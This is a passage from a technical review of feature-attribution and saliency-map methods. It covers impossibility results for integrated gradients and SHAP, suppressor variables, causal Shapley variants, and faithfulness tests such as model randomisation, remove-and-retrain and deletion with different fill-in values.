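Both are worst cases, so a specificity of 0.9 means that the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% for any model. A user who ignores the map and rejects with probability 0.3 every time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing in this way always gives a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large class of attribution methods, no rule does better:

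specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the reference input. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients, expected gradients and the usual form of SHAP, which treats the features as independent, have both properties. The theorem does not apply to LIME, Grad-CAM or plain gradients, because they are not complete.

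The first of the two assumptions is that the feature can take values above and below its current value, and that some reference inputs lie outside the range the user is asking about, as a black reference image usually does. The second is that, whatever the model does inside that range, the class of possible models includes ones that do the same there and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Sufficiently large networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, can represent any function of this kind.

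The one-feature model f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) shows how the proof works. With reference input 0, its integrated gradients score at x = 2 is 1, although the function is flat there. The function f(x) = x/2 also scores 1 at x = 2, but it is rising there. A third function starts at 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1.5 and then falls with slope 1. It scores 1 at x = 2 as well, although raising x there lowers the output. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for all three functions, regardless of what they do around x = 2.

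In general, one can choose any behaviour near the input and then tilt the straight pieces that lie further from it until the average output over the reference inputs gives the desired score. Linearity extends this from one feature to many. So for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same scores φ. The user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, h(φ), for both models. The specificity is then at most 1 − h(φ) and the sensitivity at most h(φ), so they sum to at most 1.

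With an attribution prior, the desired score for a pixel can be zero. A penalty can reduce a shoulder pixel's integrated gradients score to zero at some image while the output still rises or falls as that pixel's value changes.

### How often the score misleads

A worst case would matter little in practice if misleading scores were rare. To examine this, Bilodeau and colleagues looked at functions of the form axⁿ − x, which are too simple for the theorem to apply. Take n = 2, so that

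f(x) = ax² − x,

and explain the output at x = 1 with two reference inputs, 0.8 and −0.8, that are equally likely. The output at x = 1 is a − 1. The average output over the references is 0.64a, because the two −x terms cancel. The score is the difference, 0.36a − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1.

At a = 1 the score is −0.64 but the slope is +1, so a user who concludes from the negative score that raising x would lower the output is wrong. The score is negative because of the distant reference, −0.8. The score is +0.16 against 0.8 and −1.44 against −0.8, which average to −0.64.

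The score and the slope have opposite signs whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time if a follows a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate lies between 25% and 50% for every power n of 2 or more, assuming that the references average zero and their nth powers average between 0.5 and 1. With only one feature, every complete method gives the same score, so switching from integrated gradients to SHAP would not help.

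They also ran experiments with trained networks on five standard tabular datasets (about wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three image collections (MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature would raise or lower the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

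SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables, but all methods were close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a gradient to describe them well.

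Part of the failure at predicting direction arose because Bilodeau and colleagues took a higher score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. For the linear model f(x) = x at x = −1 with reference 0, the score is −1 although the slope is +1, because the feature lies below its reference. Dividing the score by the feature's value minus its reference would give the right direction. This problem may help explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, which no value can lie below, than when it was the average. The theorem avoids the problem because it covers every possible rule for interpreting the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite published work that interprets the scores as they did.

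The image experiments also leave open whether a map can reveal dependence on a whole region, such as a shoulder, because each feature was a single pixel and only ten pixels were sampled at a time. The theorem does extend to groups of features, though.

### When a score does carry information

In a linear model, the integrated gradients score is the feature's weight times its distance from the reference. Dividing the score by that distance gives the weight, which describes the feature's effect at every input. Plain gradients reliably describe how the output responds to very small changes in the input, because they are derivatives. Integrated gradients and SHAP scores are not guaranteed to do this, however small the change, because they also depend on the output at distant reference inputs.

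How small a step has to be depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes, which the map does not show. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make the problem precise for tabular data. They consider a user who knows what class of functions the model belongs to and what it predicts for one input. Many functions in the class fit that prediction, and the explanation the user then receives may rule some of them out. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a set of predictions for those inputs that was possible before.

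By this definition, a gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, even if their steepness is limited. This is because a tiny wiggle around the input can give the function almost any gradient there without changing its predictions at a finite number of other inputs. If there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change, such a wiggle is impossible and the gradient becomes informative. The corresponding result for SHAP concerns decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. SHAP scores are informative if the number of questions in a row is limited, but not otherwise.

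The result for SHAP holds even for models that add up one tree per feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models, yet the scores do not limit what the model predicts for other inputs. A completely accurate explanation of one case may therefore fail to support any conclusion about another. Günther and colleagues also show that collecting a finite number of explanations does not solve the problem.

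Their definition is easy to satisfy, since an explanation need only exclude something within a tiny region around the input. The negative results are therefore stronger than the positive ones. They recommend reporting, along with the explanation, how stable the model or its gradient is.

Attribution priors face the same problem. If image networks could represent any differentiable function, zero gradients outside the mask at every training image would not constrain the predictions on other images. Yet penalising the gradient inside the grey squares restored the accuracy of Ross and colleagues' digit classifier on new images. Such success must depend on something the theorems leave out, most likely that training tends to find fairly smooth functions. Whether a prior will work for a given network and dataset therefore has to be tested by experiment.

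A user with access to the model can also query it directly, without the map. Suppose the output never changes by more than the pixel's value does, and the user wants to detect any output change of 0.01 or more as the pixel's value rises by up to 0.05. If the output changes by 0.01, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range. A query that sets the pixel to a random value in the range therefore has at least a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference, and eleven such queries detect one with a probability above 90%. The test gives no false positives, because a model that ignores the pixel gives the same output every time.

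Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind and extend it to groups of pixels, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the group. For ten pixels and the same thresholds, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries are enough. That is feasible for a small watermark but not for thousands of pixels, unless the user changes them all together. However many queries the user makes, they can show only whether the model's output depends on the pixels, not whether a good model's output should.

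### Suppressor variables

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to linear models, whose weights anyone can read. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people misinterpret maps even of these models. They propose a requirement called the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if a score significantly different from zero always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

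feature xⱼ has a non-zero score ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent.

A radiologist who sees a map highlighting a region that has nothing to do with the disease might infer that the region must be linked to the disease in the training data, and therefore that the model has learned a shortcut. The first inference is valid only if the attribution method has the statistical association property.

Many popular methods lack it, as a small example shows. Haufe and colleagues call it Example A. Let y be +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, with equal numbers of each, and let the two features be

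x₁ = y + η₁ and x₂ = η₂.

Here η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with variances 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Only x₁ contains information about the disease. A model given only x₂ would be right half the time.

Because the two noises are correlated, however, x₂ gives a good idea of how much noise there is in x₁. The best estimate of η₁ is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations times x₂:

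0.8 × (√0.8 / √0.5) × x₂ ≈ 1.01x₂.

The best classifier subtracts this estimate from x₁ and checks whether the result is positive. Its weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, are about 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so x₂ has the larger weight in magnitude even though it is unrelated to the disease.

The subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises accuracy from about 87% with x₁ alone to about 97%. A suppressor variable is a feature like x₂ that has no association with the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

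*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that a range of attribution methods give for this classifier. The gradient is the pair of weights, and LIME's scores are approximately proportional to them. SHAP in its usual form multiplies each weight by the feature's value, giving 0.70x₁ and −0.71x₂. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero give the same scores. All these methods highlight x₂.

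Suppressors can easily arise in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women and that doctors diagnose from a marker in the body. If the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, a good model will use the patient's sex to correct for the difference. A clinician who sees sex highlighted on the map may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. For images, Haufe and colleagues suggest lighting and weather as possible suppressors. In an X-ray, a patch of background could similarly help a model correct for exposure.

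### Rejecting or penalising a suppressor

An expert could not tell from the map alone whether x₂ is a suppressor or a shortcut, because no method that uses only the model can distinguish the two. In a different dataset, x₂ could equal −y plus noise that is independent of the noise in x₁ and has almost the same variance. Here x₂ is strong evidence about the disease, and if this link exists at only one hospital, it is a shortcut. The best classifier for these data has the same weights as before, 0.70 and −0.71. The two classifiers are therefore the same function, even though one has learned a shortcut and the other is correcting for noise. For any given input, their gradients are identical, and so are their integrated gradients scores if the reference is the same.

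*Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks on images. A model may use a watermark to remove unwanted variation, and attributions alone cannot distinguish this from shortcut learning. The paper adds that such a model is not necessarily less accurate on images without the watermark.

Rejecting the classifier in Example A in favour of one that uses only x₁ would reduce accuracy from 97% to 87% if new patients resemble the old ones. If the two noises are uncorrelated at another hospital but have the same variances, subtracting x₂ adds noise instead of removing it, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 81%, below the simpler model's 87%. The expert who rejected the classifier would then have been right, although x₂ was never a shortcut. To decide well, the expert needs to know whether the relation between x₁ and x₂ will hold at the new hospital, and the map contains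 no information about that.

An attribution prior builds the same decision into training. If a developer marks x₂ as irrelevant and the penalty is strong enough to remove its weight, the model loses the same ten percentage points on patients like those in the training data. The output of the best classifier is statistically independent of x₂, because the subtraction removes exactly the part of x₁ that x₂ can predict. Without x₂, the model's output is proportional to x₁ and has a correlation of about 0.53 with x₂, so the penalty removes x₂ from the map but makes the predictions vary with it.

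This can matter for fairness when the suppressor is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high score for such an attribute may mean only that the model is removing variation related to it from other features. Rieger and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results on reoffending.

Deleting features to check the map would not reveal the problem. Setting x₂ to zero in Example A lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. In many faithfulness tests, such a drop counts as confirmation that the feature deserved its high score. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these tests share the limitation of the methods they are supposed to check.

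### Describing the model or describing the world

One can reply that attributions are meant to describe the model, not the world. The classifier multiplies x₂ by −0.71, so changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the output. A map that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide this dependence.

Researchers have long had a similar dispute over SHAP's two rules for filling in hidden features. The usual rule, which ignores the known features, gives interventional SHAP, and the other gives conditional SHAP. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for managing risk because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that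 neither is right in general and the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data.

The reply is correct about what the scores measure, but it does not justify the conclusions that people draw from them. Haufe and colleagues point out that users have different goals. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs only needs to know which features the model uses. A physician checking that a model does not rely on something biologically irrelevant also needs to know how that feature is related to the disease and to the other features. Anyone who defends attributions as descriptions of the model alone therefore cannot infer from an implausible map that the model is faulty, and that inference is the main reason for showing maps to experts.

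The conditional version of SHAP does not help either. Wilming and colleagues calculated its scores for Example A and found that x₂ still gets a non-zero score, which also depends on the value of x₁. For complex models, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues means that integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP also do not reliably describe the model's behaviour near the input.

### Using knowledge about the data

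Methods that avoid suppressors need information about the data as well as the model. The simplest is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For x₂ in Example A, the covariance is 0.70 times the covariance of the two features minus 0.71 times the variance of x₂:

0.70 × 0.51 − 0.71 × 0.50 ≈ 0.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this idea to complex models. Their method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model near one input with a linear model, as LIME does. It then converts the linear model's weights into scores that account for how the features vary together. After extensive tuning, it gave fewer high scores to irrelevant features than the other methods tested on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that includes non-linear tasks.

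Looking at features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let y = x₁ × x₂. Neither feature alone helps predict y, but together they determine it. Each feature has zero covariance with the output, even for a perfect model. Taken literally, the statistical association property would also require both features' scores to be zero.

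Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the benefit of considering features together without rewarding suppressors. The name is short for causal context Shapley. They explain it with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. C averages 60, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

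Breakfast has no influence on who has diabetes, but it affects how a doctor should interpret a glucose reading. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if C was 20 and about 21% if C was 60, because a larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts a negative score, as if they protected against diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Once we know its value, the causes become associated even if they were independent before.

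Martin and Haufe start from Shapley values for the expected target instead of the model's output, where S is the set of features already known:

φ(xⱼ) = average over S of (E[y | xⱼ, S] − E[y | S]).

In cc-Shapley, the features in S are set from outside instead of observed:

φcc(xⱼ) = average over S of (E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]).

The notation do(S), from causal inference, means that someone fixes the values of the features in S, so their usual causes no longer affect them. Both averages use the standard Shapley weights.

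The cc-Shapley score of breakfast is zero because C gives no information about diabetes in either of the two situations we compare. In the first, no other feature is known. In the second, we fix the glucose value by hand, so it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Glucose gets a non-zero score, part of which reflects how much more informative a reading is when the size of the breakfast is known. The argument for breakfast also gives x₂ in Example A a score of zero. In the example with y = x₁ × x₂, both features get non-zero scores, as they should, because they cause the target.

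Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always scores zero if the causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which, has no path that could make the feature associated with the target. An earlier causal variant, do-Shapley, intervenes on the scored feature too. In the breakfast example, do-Shapley gives even glucose a score of zero, because changing a patient's glucose reading doesn't cause or cure diabetes.

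They tested cc-Shapley in simulations and on one real dataset. In a second simulated diabetes task, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk, while cc-Shapley values made it appear to raise the risk, which agrees with medical knowledge. The real data were concentrations of eight proteins whose causal relations biologists have established. For two of the three proteins shown in the main results, the cc-Shapley scores were closer than the ordinary scores to what each protein indicates by itself. The real-data result is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct scores for real data.

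The method requires the causal graph, which is rarely available and often takes expert knowledge to construct. It also requires fitting two additional models for every pair of a feature and a set S, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. The scores describe how features relate to the target in the data, not how a particular trained model behaves, so they cannot show whether a given classifier has learned a shortcut. Martin and Haufe also exclude images, because a causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning. In a chest X-ray, the same pixel may show the heart in one patient and the lung in another.

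## Tests that randomise the model or remove the highlighted pixels

Researchers can test a map's faithfulness by changing the model and checking that the map changes too, or by removing the highest-scoring pixels and checking that the prediction gets worse. Neither test needs a human-drawn mask, so a map can't score well merely by looking plausible.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests. In the model parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down towards the input. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, and they computed a new map of the same image after each one. In a variant, they randomised only one layer. By the last step of the full test, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map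 that still looks the same cannot depend on what the network learned.

In the data test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the training labels so that they no longer match the images, then train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network can only guess. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

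"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity of two maps in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, and the paper computes it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The paper also correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each map.

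Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still highlighted most of the digit in an MNIST image.

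These maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single layer of 3 × 3 filters. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter units around it are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant. It changes only where the image does. A person looking for evidence of a bird expects to see its outline, and so can easily mistake such a map for an explanation.

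The result for integrated gradients depended on the similarity measure. The bird from the test image was still visible in the saliency map after many randomisation steps, and the rank correlation between maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When signs were included, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose two linear models have unrelated random weights, and a digit covers a fifth of the input image, with ink pixels equal to 1 and background pixels equal to 0. With a black reference input, each pixel's score is its value times its weight, so every background pixel scores zero in both maps. The rank correlation of the absolute scores is still about 0.98. The rank correlation of the signed scores is about zero, because half the ink pixels now rank below the background and half above it, and the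 two models differ in which pixels these are.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication by the input's distance from the reference. Without it, integrated gradients became sensitive to randomisation, and the SSIM between the original and randomised maps roughly halved. On a text classifier, the maps changed even with the multiplication. The model receives each word as a long list of numbers with no visual structure, and the scores for these numbers largely cancel when the software sums them into one score per word. Integrated gradients therefore fails the test partly because the inputs are images and partly because the sign of the scores is discarded.

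### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task also affects the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, and a trained network should too. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks and would not count against the attribution method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image from a random one. In the first, they erased the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. In the second, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the second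 task it highlighted only the photograph that mattered. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to distinguish between methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass.

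In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that two kinds of test rank saliency methods differently. They replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients, but those two methods do better than it on randomisation tests.

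Part of the reason is that noise can pass for sensitivity. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance, so this factor is close to zero, and a low similarity counts as a good result. A method that ignored the model and returned noise would score almost perfectly. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so SSIM cannot separate their dependence on the weights from their noisiness.

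Binder and colleagues also show that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strongly active regions also tend to stay influential. If one group of units has activations at least ten times those of another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next unit's positive input under random weights is at most about 3%. In ResNet-34, connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged preserve even more, and the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomised one layer.

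They accept that maps should depend on the weights, but recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about intact lower layers explains why a good map might change only partly during the early steps. A map that stays the same at the last step, when no layer is intact, still fails the test.

Later versions of the test address the measurement problem. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes one version that averages over several samples to reduce noise, and another that checks whether the map becomes more complex after randomisation instead of measuring similarity. The original test is still used. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers cumulatively from the top down and from the bottom up, and also one at a time. In both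 cumulative runs, its maps lost their structure after the first randomised layer. The test can also still detect methods that ignore the class. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) found that maps built only from a network's activations barely change when the classifier at the top is randomised.

### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

Deletion and insertion tests keep the model fixed and change the image. For deletion, software blanks out the highest-scoring part of the image, records the model's confidence, and repeats this with the next part until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a large area is good.

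A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

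Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain, separates the two effects by retraining. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train new networks on the altered images, and measure accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-scoring pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should drop sharply. They repeat the training five times for each method and each fraction of pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 90% of the pixels removed, for photographs of food (Food-101) and birds (Birdsnap).

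| Order of removal | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Removing the pixels that plain gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients rated highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad rated highest reduced it even less. Two variants that also use noisy copies of the image did far better than random selection. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

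Retraining solves one problem and creates another, because the retrained network is not the one that the map describes. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their method with sixteen artificial features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0.

Only four entries of a are non-zero, so four features contain all of the signal z, while d spreads the shared noise η over all sixteen. The researchers removed the other twelve features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they treat as a false result. With retraining, it stayed level until those twelve were gone. But the twelve features are suppressors, like x₂ in Example A. The fitted model uses them to cancel the noise, so removing them does disrupt it. A retrained model cancels the noise with the four features that remain. Deletion without retraining therefore describes the original model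 better here, although remove-and-retrain better shows where the information lies.

Redundant features cause a similar difficulty, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a metal marker and a difference in contrast both reveal which hospital took an X-ray, and the model uses only the marker. A faithful map highlights the marker, but a new network trained on images without it can learn the contrast instead and lose no accuracy, so the map gets a bad score.

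### Better scores without more information

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map can improve its score while losing all information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals pixel 1. Some models rely on pixel 1 and others on pixel 2, and a faithful map highlights whichever one the model uses. When it highlights pixel 2, removing that pixel leaves the label fully predictable, so the map scores poorly. A map that always highlights pixel 1 gets the best possible score, because removing that pixel always destroys the label, even though the map is the same for every model. A map can therefore score well by reflecting only the data, and can beat a faithful map even when it hides a model's reliance on the wrong pixel.

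The effect also appeared in real images. Blurring a finished saliency map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. On ROAD, a variant designed to correct flaws in the original benchmark, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81.

The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered missing pixels but not a large missing area. When Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% with random single pixels removed and 28% with one random rectangle removed, although neither choice used the model. The smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in scores between methods.

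This puts the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in doubt. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of the two methods' large lead may come from that difference. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same pattern with its own method, which scored slightly below Grad-CAM but caught up once the researchers smoothed its maps. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to the scores.

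### The fill-in value: a breast MRI study

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most medical studies use deletion and insertion, which require researchers to choose what replaces the deleted pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined that choice in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts each image into patches and combines them using weights called attention, to classify MRI scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested the maps on 116 scans. The model's accuracy was only 57%, though its AUC for malignant cases was 0.81.

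They removed patches in four ways. The first two filled the patch with black or white, using values far outside the range of any test scan. The third filled it with the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's calculations without filling it. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for several saliency methods, where lower is better. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

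| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black filling, Grad-CAM beats random removal by 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random removal by 0.176, and HiResCAM is also clearly better than random. A researcher who used only black filling might have concluded that none of the maps were meaningful. All the scores under black filling are close to one third, which is what a model that gave the same output for every scan would average over the three classes. The first few black patches probably make the image unreadable to the model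 wherever they are.

The top two methods also swap ranks depending on what replaces the removed pixels, but their confidence intervals always overlap, so this study does not show which is better. Attention masking avoids strange pixel values, but the model still receives fewer patches than it does with a complete scan.

Part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from producing a map for a specified class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three classes, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. They also found that a map's appearance was a poor guide to its score. In the malignant case they show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others even though Grad-CAM had one of the two best scores.

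### Grad-CAM and the part of the image a network cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests and ranked near the top in the breast MRI study, but it can highlight regions that have no effect on the output because it gives each channel a single weight, the average gradient over the whole grid. For example, suppose a channel has an upper and a lower cell, both with activation 1, and the class score is 2 × upper + 0 × lower. The gradients are 2 and 0, which average 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 1, so the two cells get the same score, although the lower one has no effect on the class score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the upper cell gets 2 and the lower one gets 0.

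Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that this is what to expect in a simple network with random weights. The network has one layer of V filters followed by a linear output, and they set to zero all output weights for the lower half of the grid. If V is greater than 20, then

expected Grad-CAM score of a cell ≥ c × (V − 20)/√V × ‖m‖,

where m is the patch of the image that the cell responds to, ‖m‖ is its overall brightness (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and c is a positive constant. The bound holds in the disconnected half as well. Any patch there that is not completely black has a positive expected score.

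The theorem covers only untrained networks, so they also trained a realistic one. They took VGG16, a standard image network, and permanently cut the connections from the lower part of its last convolutional layer, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still put the correct label among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the cut. They then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same category in the hidden part.

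The error is the size of the map in the hidden part divided by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared scores. Grad-CAM's error averaged 22.7% on one set of images and 21.6% on the other. A uniform map would get 49%, so Grad-CAM gives more weight to the visible part, but it still puts substantial weight on pixels that cannot affect the prediction. Six other methods of the same family also highlighted the hidden part, while HiResCAM's error was exactly zero.

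HiResCAM comes out ahead on this test but scores worse than Grad-CAM on deletion in the breast MRI study. The networks differ, since a transformer mixes information between patches and has no region that is cut off from the output. The tests also differ, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues check whether a map gives scores to regions with no influence, whereas deletion checks how it ranks patches that all have some influence. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from their own experiments that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly, because each relies on implicit assumptions.

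A map could pass all these tests even if the model were unfit for use. Suppose the heart classifier of Viviano and colleagues recognises the imaging centre from the patient's shoulder, and its map highlights the shoulder. Randomising the weights would remove the highlight, and covering the shoulder would lower the model's confidence. Retraining without those pixels would also reduce accuracy, as long as the test images came from the same two centres in the same proportions and nothing else in the image identified the centre. Each result would correctly confirm that the map tracks the model's sensitivity to one kind of change, but none would show that the shoulder is bad evidence for an enlarged heart, because all these tests keep the link between centre and disease as it was in training.

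## Tests with a known, planted cue

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the data, such as a watermark on every image of one class, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. A faithful map should then highlight the watermark. This brings researchers closer to a right answer than randomising the model or deleting pixels, which they can do without knowing what the correct map looks like. These tests also imitate what developers most want maps to do, which is to reveal a shortcut before a model goes into use.

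### Forcing a model to use the cue

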